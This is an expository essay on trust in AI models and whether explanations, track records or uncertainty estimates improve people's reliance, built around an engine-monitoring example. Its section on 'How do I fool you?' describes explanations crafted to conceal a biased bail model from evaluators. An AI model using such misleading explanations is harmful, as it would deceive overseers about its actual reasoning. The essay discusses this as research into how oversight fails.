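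A planner may also follow the monitor without trusting it. She may suspect that its recommendation to remove an engine is wrong, but follow it because she has 20 engines to assess by evening and company rules require her to. Lee and See list workload and the operator's confidence in her own judgement among the factors other than trust that affect reliance. A log of how often planners follow the monitor therefore doesn't measure how much they trust it.

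Too much trust and too little both cause problems. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, so that it varies with the part of the system and the situation. An engineer who trusts the monitor equally on short and long flights may have the right level of trust on average but the wrong level on every long flight.

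Trustworthiness is a property of the model, not of the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of satisfying that contract. A contract is a stated behaviour that the user expects. One possible contract is that the 95% intervals contain the true life of 95% of engines on our present routes. Another is that the predicted life is within five cycles of the truth. A monitor could easily satisfy the first but not the second, so calling it trustworthy makes little sense without naming the contract.

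### A good monitor trusted for a bad reason

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose an engineer trusts an engine monitor because its screens look professional. The monitor happens to be accurate, because the supplier had a large budget and spent it on both the screens and the model, but her trust is still unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by changing how well the model works and measuring whether the user's trust changes. If the supplier installed a defective update behind the same screens, this engineer would trust the monitor as much as before, while a colleague who compares its predictions with what mechanics find inside the engines would soon trust it less.

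Trust in a model is justified when it rests on good grounds for thinking the model reliable in the case at hand. Justified trust is usually also warranted, but not always. Suppose an airline accepts a monitor if its 95% intervals contain the true lives of at least 47 out of 50 test engines. A monitor whose intervals contain the true life only 85% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If an engineer trusts such a monitor because it passed, her trust is justified by the test result but not warranted, because the monitor does not meet the contract's requirement of 95% coverage.

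### The argument from explanation to justified trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe a kind of trust that users gain by understanding how a model really reasons and finding that it reasons as they think it should. Applied to a single prediction, the argument that explanations justify trust has five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user can tell a good reason from a bad one.
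4. What the explanation shows bears on whether this prediction is right.
5. The user acts on it.

If all five premises hold, she will tend to follow the predictions she has good reason to believe and override the others. The first four give her those reasons, and the fifth turns them into appropriate reliance. The argument needs all five, and if each held independently in 90% of cases, they would all hold in only 59%.

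**Faithfulness.** Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that LIME and SHAP only rationalise a prediction after the fact. They point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one place but cannot follow it everywhere. Suppose a monitor's variance is the square of a scaled temperature reading. The straight line that touches this curve at a reading of 3 gives a variance of 15 at a reading of 4, close to the true 16, but only 51 at a reading of 10, where the true variance is 100.

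*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system and help her justify her decisions. This is a good reply for an engineer asking about one engine, if someone has measured how far the approximation holds. The argument then requires only that the explanation be faithful enough over the range of readings that matters to her.

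**Understanding.** A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who misreads it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, imagine a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. The explanation "Dust detector: +2" is just as easy to misread. It means the dust reading raises the stated variance by 2 above a baseline, but an engineer could take it to mean the detector is faulty.

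She doesn't have to understand the whole network to avoid this mistake. Jacovi and colleagues compare the model to a doctor who cites medical studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as he knows they are respectable and support what the doctor says. Similarly, an engineer can use the dust score if she knows which output it describes and what the baseline is, and a supplier can teach her both. The premise is therefore plausible for trained users, but much less plausible for others who happen to see the screen.

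**Good and bad reasons.** Jacovi and colleagues concede that a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a field will not gain this kind of trust, even from a model simple enough to read. Experts have an idea of good reasoning, but it can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Before those trials, they would have thought a model that recommended a smaller operation had bad reasons.

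People can also find a reason appealing simply because they share it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose between three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of the choices, appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. This suggests that the appeal of a reason is poor evidence that the conclusion is right. However, the dilemmas had no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that people misjudge the reasons for a prediction.

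The best reply is that users needn't recognise every good reason if they can recognise some bad ones. A doctor can tell that the word "portable" on an X-ray is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, even if she can't say exactly what the network should have used. Babic and colleagues give an example that supports this reply, although they use it to show that understanding is not sufficient for trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair formula for allocating donor organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. The explanation would make people trust the formula less, and their distrust would be justified.

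Wrong predictions often have sensible explanations. Two engines can have the same readings and the same explanation, and one can still fail much earlier than the other. Suppose 80% of a monitor's predictions are right, and its explanations look sensible for 95% of the right predictions and 85% of the wrong ones. A sensible explanation then raises the probability that a prediction is right from 80% to only 82%, while an odd one lowers it to 57%. With these numbers, a sensible explanation should barely increase an engineer's trust in a prediction, but an odd one gives her a strong reason to check it.

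An explanation can justify trust much better if it shows where a model tends to be right. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is correct only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose such a model is right about 90% of engines on short routes and 10% of engines on long ones, and the airline has equal numbers of each. A user who learns this can accept its answers on short routes, reverse them on long ones, and be right 90% of the time. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes, and add in a footnote that calibrated probabilities can provide this too. Some explanations can therefore justify trust, but a good uncertainty estimate might do so without any explanation.

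The planner with 20 engines to assess may read a faithful explanation, understand it, see that the reason is bad and follow the monitor anyway. She still has good grounds for distrust, but they have no practical benefit unless she acts on them. An airline could change its procedure, for example by requiring a second opinion whenever an explanation names a reading that an engineer has marked as suspect. Experiments can test whether people act on explanations without such rules.

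The premises support justified distrust more strongly than justified trust. One clearly bad reason can be enough to doubt a prediction, but a prediction made for a good reason can still be wrong in many other ways.

### A track record instead of an explanation

Many philosophers think that trust in a model should rest on evidence that it works rather than on an explanation of how it works. Babic and colleagues point out that people have good reason to trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Their trust rests on clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. Plausible explanations can also mislead, as in the mastectomy case, where one helped keep a worse treatment in use until someone tested it.

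Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, turn this idea into a theory called computational reliabilism, which concerns computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to check. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Similarly, in their theory, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine made today's by luck.

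Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether several different models give the same result.
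- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because individual experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

An airline could apply most of this to an engine monitor without any feature scores. It could compare predicted with actual lifespans for engines outside the training data, and check whether a different type of model also predicts an early failure. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. He contrasts it with transparency, which justifies an output by what happens inside the algorithm. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medicine and concludes that reliability gives doctors reason to trust an AI system's results. Smart, James and colleagues, in *Why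 Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, suggest that people already implicitly take this attitude to machine learning.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those aims. Treating interpretability as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. For example, an airline that wants intervals with the right coverage can measure the coverage. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that interacting with a model as a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

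Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic theory but make three changes. First, reliability should be attributed to the user and the machine together, since the novice and the expert form different beliefs from the same "door, 100%". Second, the required reliability should rise with the stakes. If an inspection would certainly prevent a failure that costs 10 times as much as the inspection, skipping the inspection makes sense when the chance of failure is below 10%. If the failure would cost 1,000 times as much, the chance must be below 0.1%. Third, most users cannot assess reliability themselves, so they need independent certifiers. The certifiers need to know the system's main components and design choices to know what kinds of error to look for. Even a justification based on testing therefore needs some information about how the model works inside.

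A monitor's track record is hard to collect for engines. An airline would need to see a monitor catch about 300 failures without a miss to be reasonably sure that it misses fewer than 1% of them, because a monitor that misses 1% still has a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. Airlines seldom let engines run to failure, so unlike aspirin, which had millions of users, a monitor may have to be judged on a few dozen engines.

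### When conditions change

Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to stay reliable "in a similar situation". The most serious objection to relying on a track record is that the user may not know whether today's situation is similar. For example, the monitor whose intervals cover 97% of short flights and 77% of long ones has 95% coverage overall when one flight in ten is long. If the airline changes its schedule so that half the flights are long, coverage falls to 87%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

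Jacovi and colleagues treat trust based on testing as trust in the test. Such trust is justified only if the test cases are like the cases the user will meet, conditions change little afterwards, and the test measures the behaviour the user trusts the model to maintain. Drug trials have the same problem, since patients in clinics often differ from patients in trials. But a model's inputs can change suddenly, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or an airline opens a desert route.

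An explanation can sometimes reveal in advance that a model will fail in a new setting. A doctor who learns that a network uses the word "portable" on X-rays can predict that it will do badly at a hospital whose X-rays carry no such label. Even a perfect record at the first hospital would not have told her this. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives two reasons to care about opacity in medical AI, one of which is that it can make it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting where developers built it. The new hospital should still run its own tests, as defenders of track records can point out, but the tests take time, and doctors would have to treat patients in the meantime without knowing how far to trust the network.

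A monitor's calibrated uncertainty intervals can warn the engineer of less predictable cases without an explanation or a new test, provided that the earlier tests covered such cases. For example, a monitor that has learned that dusty routes are less predictable will give wider intervals on those routes, and the engineer can use its record to confirm that the intervals are wide enough. To get the same warning in unfamiliar conditions, she would need the intervals to widen there too.

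A calibrated monitor is one whose stated uncertainty matched its errors on a set of past cases, so calibration is a much weaker reason to trust it in new conditions. The conformal guarantee no longer holds when the new engine differs from the old ones, and the ensemble that Nemani and colleagues tested still reported low uncertainty far from its training data. A stuck exhaust sensor causes the same problem, because the monitor's errors grow while its stated variance stays the same.

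The airline can narrow this gap by testing the warning on conditions left out of training. It could train the monitor without any desert flights, then run it on those flights and check whether the intervals widen enough to keep their coverage. If they do, and the same happens with arctic and coastal flights, the airline has some evidence that the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions. The test doesn't cover kinds of change that nobody thought to leave out. An explanation may not reveal those changes either, because it can look familiar even when the prediction is far outside the network's training data.

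### A check outside the model

Explanations, track records and uncertainty estimates all leave the engineer dependent on the monitor or on its past performance. If she also knows which sensor the uncertainty comes from, she can have a mechanic compare that sensor with a reference instrument, and the result does not depend on the network.

Users of chatbots often lack such a check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot replies that made a claim or recommendation the user could check. In 31.9% of them the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same system, much as an engineer does when she asks her monitor for a more detailed explanation.

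Suppose workshop records show that the exhaust sensor is faulty 20% of the time when its uncertainty score is unusually high. A calibration test detects 90% of faulty sensors and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If the sensor passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to under 3%. If it fails, the chance rises to 82%, and the engineer can replace the sensor and run the prediction again. These figures come from the workshop, so she can use them without knowing how faithful the attribution is. A misleading score might lead her to test the wrong sensor, but it could not change the test result.

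If a sensor passes its test, its reading was probably right, but the network may still have used it badly. If the dust detector passes, the interval stays as wide as before, but the engineer can rule out a false reading and plan for a difficult route. She can't rely on uncertainty scores to detect every fault, because a stuck sensor might never get a high score. The airline therefore still has to test its sensors routinely.

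She must also know what a working sensor can't measure. Schmidt and Blatt describe a robot that maps radiation for police officers searching a place such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead them in a contaminated laboratory even if the detector works perfectly. An officer who knows this has a good reason to distrust the map there, even if it has been accurate elsewhere.

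## Whether explaining predictions improves reliance

An engineer can have good reason to trust or distrust a monitor and still make the same decisions as before. Researchers have therefore run many experiments to test whether explanations improve decisions, with mostly disappointing results. Explanations often make people follow a model more, whether it is right or wrong. They have helped mainly in tasks where they made the model's mistakes easy to see.

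### Measuring reliance

People's answers to questionnaires about trust can differ from what they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the formula of a simple model reported more confidence in its predictions than those who saw only the output of a more complex one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But both groups kept their own estimates equally close to the model's. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave some people explanations written by an expert and showed others only the AI's confidence score. Depending on the task, 63% to 70% of those who received explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% to 57% of those who saw only the score. But the explanations did not make people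 significantly more accurate.

To measure appropriate reliance, an experimenter has to know which advice was correct and record whether people followed it. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. An experiment has to count these errors separately, because people can become more accurate without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Suppose a monitor recommends removing or keeping each of 100 engines, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Without explanations, planners follow 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of each. Because there are only two options, a planner who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision.

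| | Without explanations | With explanations | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 62 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Explanations raise accuracy by 12 percentage points here, but the planners catch only 2 of the monitor's 20 mistakes, down from 6. An airline that looked only at accuracy would call the explanations a success, although the monitor alone would be even more accurate.

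Bansal and colleagues list eight early studies in which explanations appeared to help people, but the AI would have done better alone. In Lai and Tan's study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) re-examined those results in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and noticed that the explanations had made people accept more of the AI's predictions, whether or not they were correct.

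What people would have decided without the advice also matters. Suppose a planner makes her own decisions first. On the 20 engines that the monitor gets wrong, she is right about 12 and makes the same mistake as the monitor on the other 8. After seeing its advice, she abandons 3 of her 12 right decisions, so she now agrees with 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Counting every agreement as overreliance gives a rate of 55%, while counting only the right decisions she abandoned gives 3 of 12, or 25%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind of measure. It counts overreliance only when people started with a correct answer, and underreliance only when they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered a correct one.

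For a quantity such as remaining life, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual measure, called weight of advice, is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate. A planner who expects 60 cycles, sees a prediction of 40 and settles on 45 has moved 15 of the 20 cycles, so the weight is 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how long the engine actually lasts.

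### An explanation that exposed a bad model

The best-known success for explanations comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had influenced the prediction. After that, 3 students trusted the classifier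 and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow just from seeing the pictures again, but that is unlikely to explain most of the change. The more serious limitation is that the flaw was easy to recognise. Anyone can tell that something is wrong when a classifier relies on snow, but an engineer who sees that a monitor uses fuel flow may not know whether it should. The students also judged the classifier as a whole and never had to decide which of its predictions to accept.

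Ribeiro and colleagues' other experiments suggest that explanations can help people choose between models. The team trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first, which had learned to rely on email headers and authors' names, scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both, and most chose the second, which did better on the websites despite its lower score on the standard test.

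### An explanation that hid a bad model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that explanations can also conceal a flaw. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

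Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Every explanation reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
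| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be due to chance. The trick works because a defendant's other characteristics are correlated with race and gender, so a set of rules can reproduce the model's predictions without mentioning either. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the students were evidently misled anyway.

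The students probably objected to the model because it was unfair, not because they expected it to be inaccurate, and they never used it to decide a case. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about stated trust but little about reliance. It does show that the figure suppliers are most likely to quote, how often an explanation's predictions match the model's, gives a buyer almost no protection. A better test is to change the suspicious input and rerun the model. Changing only the defendant's race would have changed some of these predictions, even if the explanation omitted race.

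Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the model through an interactive system that could explain its predictions separately for each race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem.

### Transparent models and missed errors

People miss errors even when they can see exactly how a model works, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some people saw the formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000, while others saw only the predicted price. Almost all the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour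 had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the two-feature formula made it easier to guess what the model would predict. But people who saw it followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted its predictions.

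The study also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, but not in a third, with 1,000 people. In the third, participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before learning there was a model. The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had prevented this. They tested this in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, by warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who received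 the warning corrected the model more, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference.

Rudin argued that a readable model provides its own faithful explanation. The model in these experiments did, yet people still overlooked the error. However, the experiments used only one kind of model, and each included only one or two unusual apartments. Participants also received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra by looking carefully. Professional buyers with their own money at stake might do better.

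The results suggest that a monitor should warn engineers about an unusual combination of readings before it shows any sensor scores. An airline could also ask engineers to record their own estimate before they see the monitor's. That takes time, but it would give the airline the data it needs to measure reliance properly.

### Confidence scores and explanations compared

Even without an explanation, an estimate of how likely a model is to be right can help users decide when to follow the model. Zhang and colleagues compared such estimates, called confidence scores, with feature attribution. Participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, received help from the model and then chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. The researchers deliberately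 included many uncertain cases, so the model was right only 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the participants alone.

The first experiment had 72 participants. Half of them saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They chose the model's answer considerably more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. People without the scores followed the model at roughly the same rate whatever its confidence. The scores therefore made people follow the model more where it is more reliable, as explanations should.

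In the second experiment, nine people saw Shapley values as a bar chart instead of a confidence score. They accepted the model's answer at about the same rate in certain and uncertain cases, as did people who saw neither. With only nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But confidence scores had a clear effect in a comparison group of the same size, so the charts were probably less helpful for deciding when to accept the model's answer.

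Neither kind of help significantly improved the final answers. The participants were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence, so someone who rejected an uncertain prediction usually replaced it with a guess that was no better. Where the model was confident, the participants mostly agreed with it already. A confidence score can improve decisions only if the user has better information about the doubtful cases, as an engineer who can order an inspection does.

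Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for a much larger test. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. On the reviews, people earned a bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by accepting every AI recommendation. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a law question.

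On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence score in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

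The book reviews were an exception. When people saw an explanation of the AI's answer, their accuracy on the reviews it got wrong rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see for themselves that the AI was wrong about these reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tested a design in which the AI explained its second most likely answer as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. On a law question with four possible answers, someone who correctly rejects the AI's choice still has to find the right answer among the other three.

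Better-written explanations did not help either. The law explanations came from a preparation book or from one of the researchers, who wrote a logical argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same style. The arguments therefore gave readers no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which may be much of the reason they didn't help.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work. They think people weigh this effort, not necessarily consciously, against what they would gain from a better decision, so overreliance is not an unavoidable bias.

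Suppose, for example, that a monitor gives a planner wrong advice for one engine in ten, and each wrong decision causes 200 minutes of extra work. A check that finds every mistake saves an average of 20 minutes per engine, before counting the time spent checking. If the check takes 30 minutes, the planner is better off accepting the advice without it. An explanation that reduces the check to 10 minutes makes checking worthwhile, but one that reduces it only to 25 minutes doesn't change her decision, even if it is perfectly faithful.

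This could explain why many experiments found no benefit. In a reading test, checking an AI's written explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. When an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists its ingredients, the list saves the user little work, because checking the total still requires estimating the calories in every ingredient.

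Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on simple explanations and on explanations for difficult mazes.

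These results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a route by following it to see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. Feature scores don't let a planner verify an engine's predicted remaining life in this way. She can read that exhaust temperature lowered the prediction by 15 cycles and still not know whether the engine will last 40. The score makes the prediction easier to check only if it leads her to something she can inspect, such as a sensor whose readings jumped last week.

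Developers can also force people to think, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so questionnaire scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a version.

### Explanations that cite evidence

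Quoting evidence is another way to make an answer easier to check. Gor and colleagues studied this in two live quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models now outperform. For each part of a bonus question, a team first gave its own answer. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and agreed on a final answer.

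The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have achieved 77.6%. Overreliance was only 1.7% and underreliance 3.9%. These players knew their subject well and had practiced a lot with the agents, so they were probably much better than most users at judging advice.

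Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check, because a player can compare a quoted clue with the question in a few seconds. In one case, a team abandoned its answer, which one agent had supported with 95% confidence, for the correct answer from another agent with 80% confidence, because the second agent's explanation cited the question's text.

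However, the explanations were not assigned at random. Better agents may both cite more clues and answer correctly more often, so the citations might not be what helped. When teams revised their answers, the recorded reason was an explanation in only 4.4% of cases and agreement between the agents in 54.8%.

The players also didn't always look for the right things in an explanation. They favoured explanations with quotations and with wording close to the question's. An answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation showed a good understanding of the question and the reasoning was coherent. Of the 57 features the researchers measured, only grounding in evidence was among both the six best predictors of what people chose and the six best predictors of which answers were right. Even then, an agent can misinterpret a clue that it quotes accurately.

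Agreement was a strong signal, but it could be harmful. In 31 cases, a team started with a wrong answer that one agent also gave, while the other agent gave the correct one. The teams failed to adopt the correct answer in 20 of those cases (64.5%).

Confidence scores worked much worse here than in the census experiment. When the players and agents disagreed, the scores were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had used a single model and checked that its scores matched how often it was right. The quiz agents came from different developers, and a score of 90% from one could correspond to a very different accuracy than 90% from another. An airline that buys monitors from two suppliers would have the same problem until it tested both on the same engines.

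### What the combined studies show

Individual experiments vary in their tasks, models and participants, so several researchers have combined their results. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by their own scale, which counts anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation, so the result mostly concerns the trust people reported.

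Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined accuracy instead, in a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. All the tasks had right and wrong answers. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received AI advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point.

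Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers did not document how they assigned people to groups or if they excluded many participants afterwards. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the average gain from explanations was 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval includes zero. The gain did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

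Atf and Lewis found that explanations are associated with more trust, while Haag found that they improve accuracy very little. Both findings can be true because people may trust a model more without changing what they do, as some did in the apartment experiments. They may also follow it more without making better decisions. In the earlier example, following 90% of the advice instead of 70% raised accuracy from 62% to 74% because the monitor was right 80% of the time. If it were right only half the time, accuracy would be 50% at either rate.

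A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average. It tended to do worse when the AI was more accurate than the people, and better when the people were more accurate. People who cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice from a better model, which lowers the accuracy of the pair. The beer reviewers and quiz players did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, and in both tasks people could often answer questions that the AI got wrong.

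Even if the small gain Haag reports is real, it does not establish that explanations improve appropriate reliance. The analysis counts right decisions, and people can make more of those just by following a good model more often. To tell whether people relied on the model more appropriately or only more often, experimenters would have to record each person's decision before and after the advice, then report separately how often right advice corrected a wrong decision and how often wrong advice replaced a right one.

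## Whether explaining uncertainty, or showing each source, improves reliance

Explaining a model's uncertainty might help people catch its mistakes by pointing them to what could be wrong. The experiments that come closest to naming the sensor responsible for the uncertainty involve used cars, fact-checking, wine and puzzles. Their results are also mostly disappointing, although several of the experiments gave the explanations little chance to help.

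### Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications

Showing what an AI concludes from each source alone is one way to reveal where its advice comes from. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone received an overall verdict on each listing from GPT-5.1, a language model that can also process images. Half the participants also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, such as mileage and age. Half of each group also received short written explanations. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

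People who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7% vs. 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% vs. 41.9%). The AI's overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars, so for every 100 cars, this group made about 3.7 more right decisions when the AI was right and 1.5 fewer when it was wrong. The net gain of 2.2 was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect gains below about 3.7. If both changes stayed the same size with a less accurate AI, showing separate verdicts would lead to fewer right decisions overall whenever the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

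The whole effect came from cars on which the two sources agreed:

| Photo and specification verdicts | Participants' response | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two verdicts agree made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. The agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because both verdicts came from the same language model and an error about the car market could have affected both.

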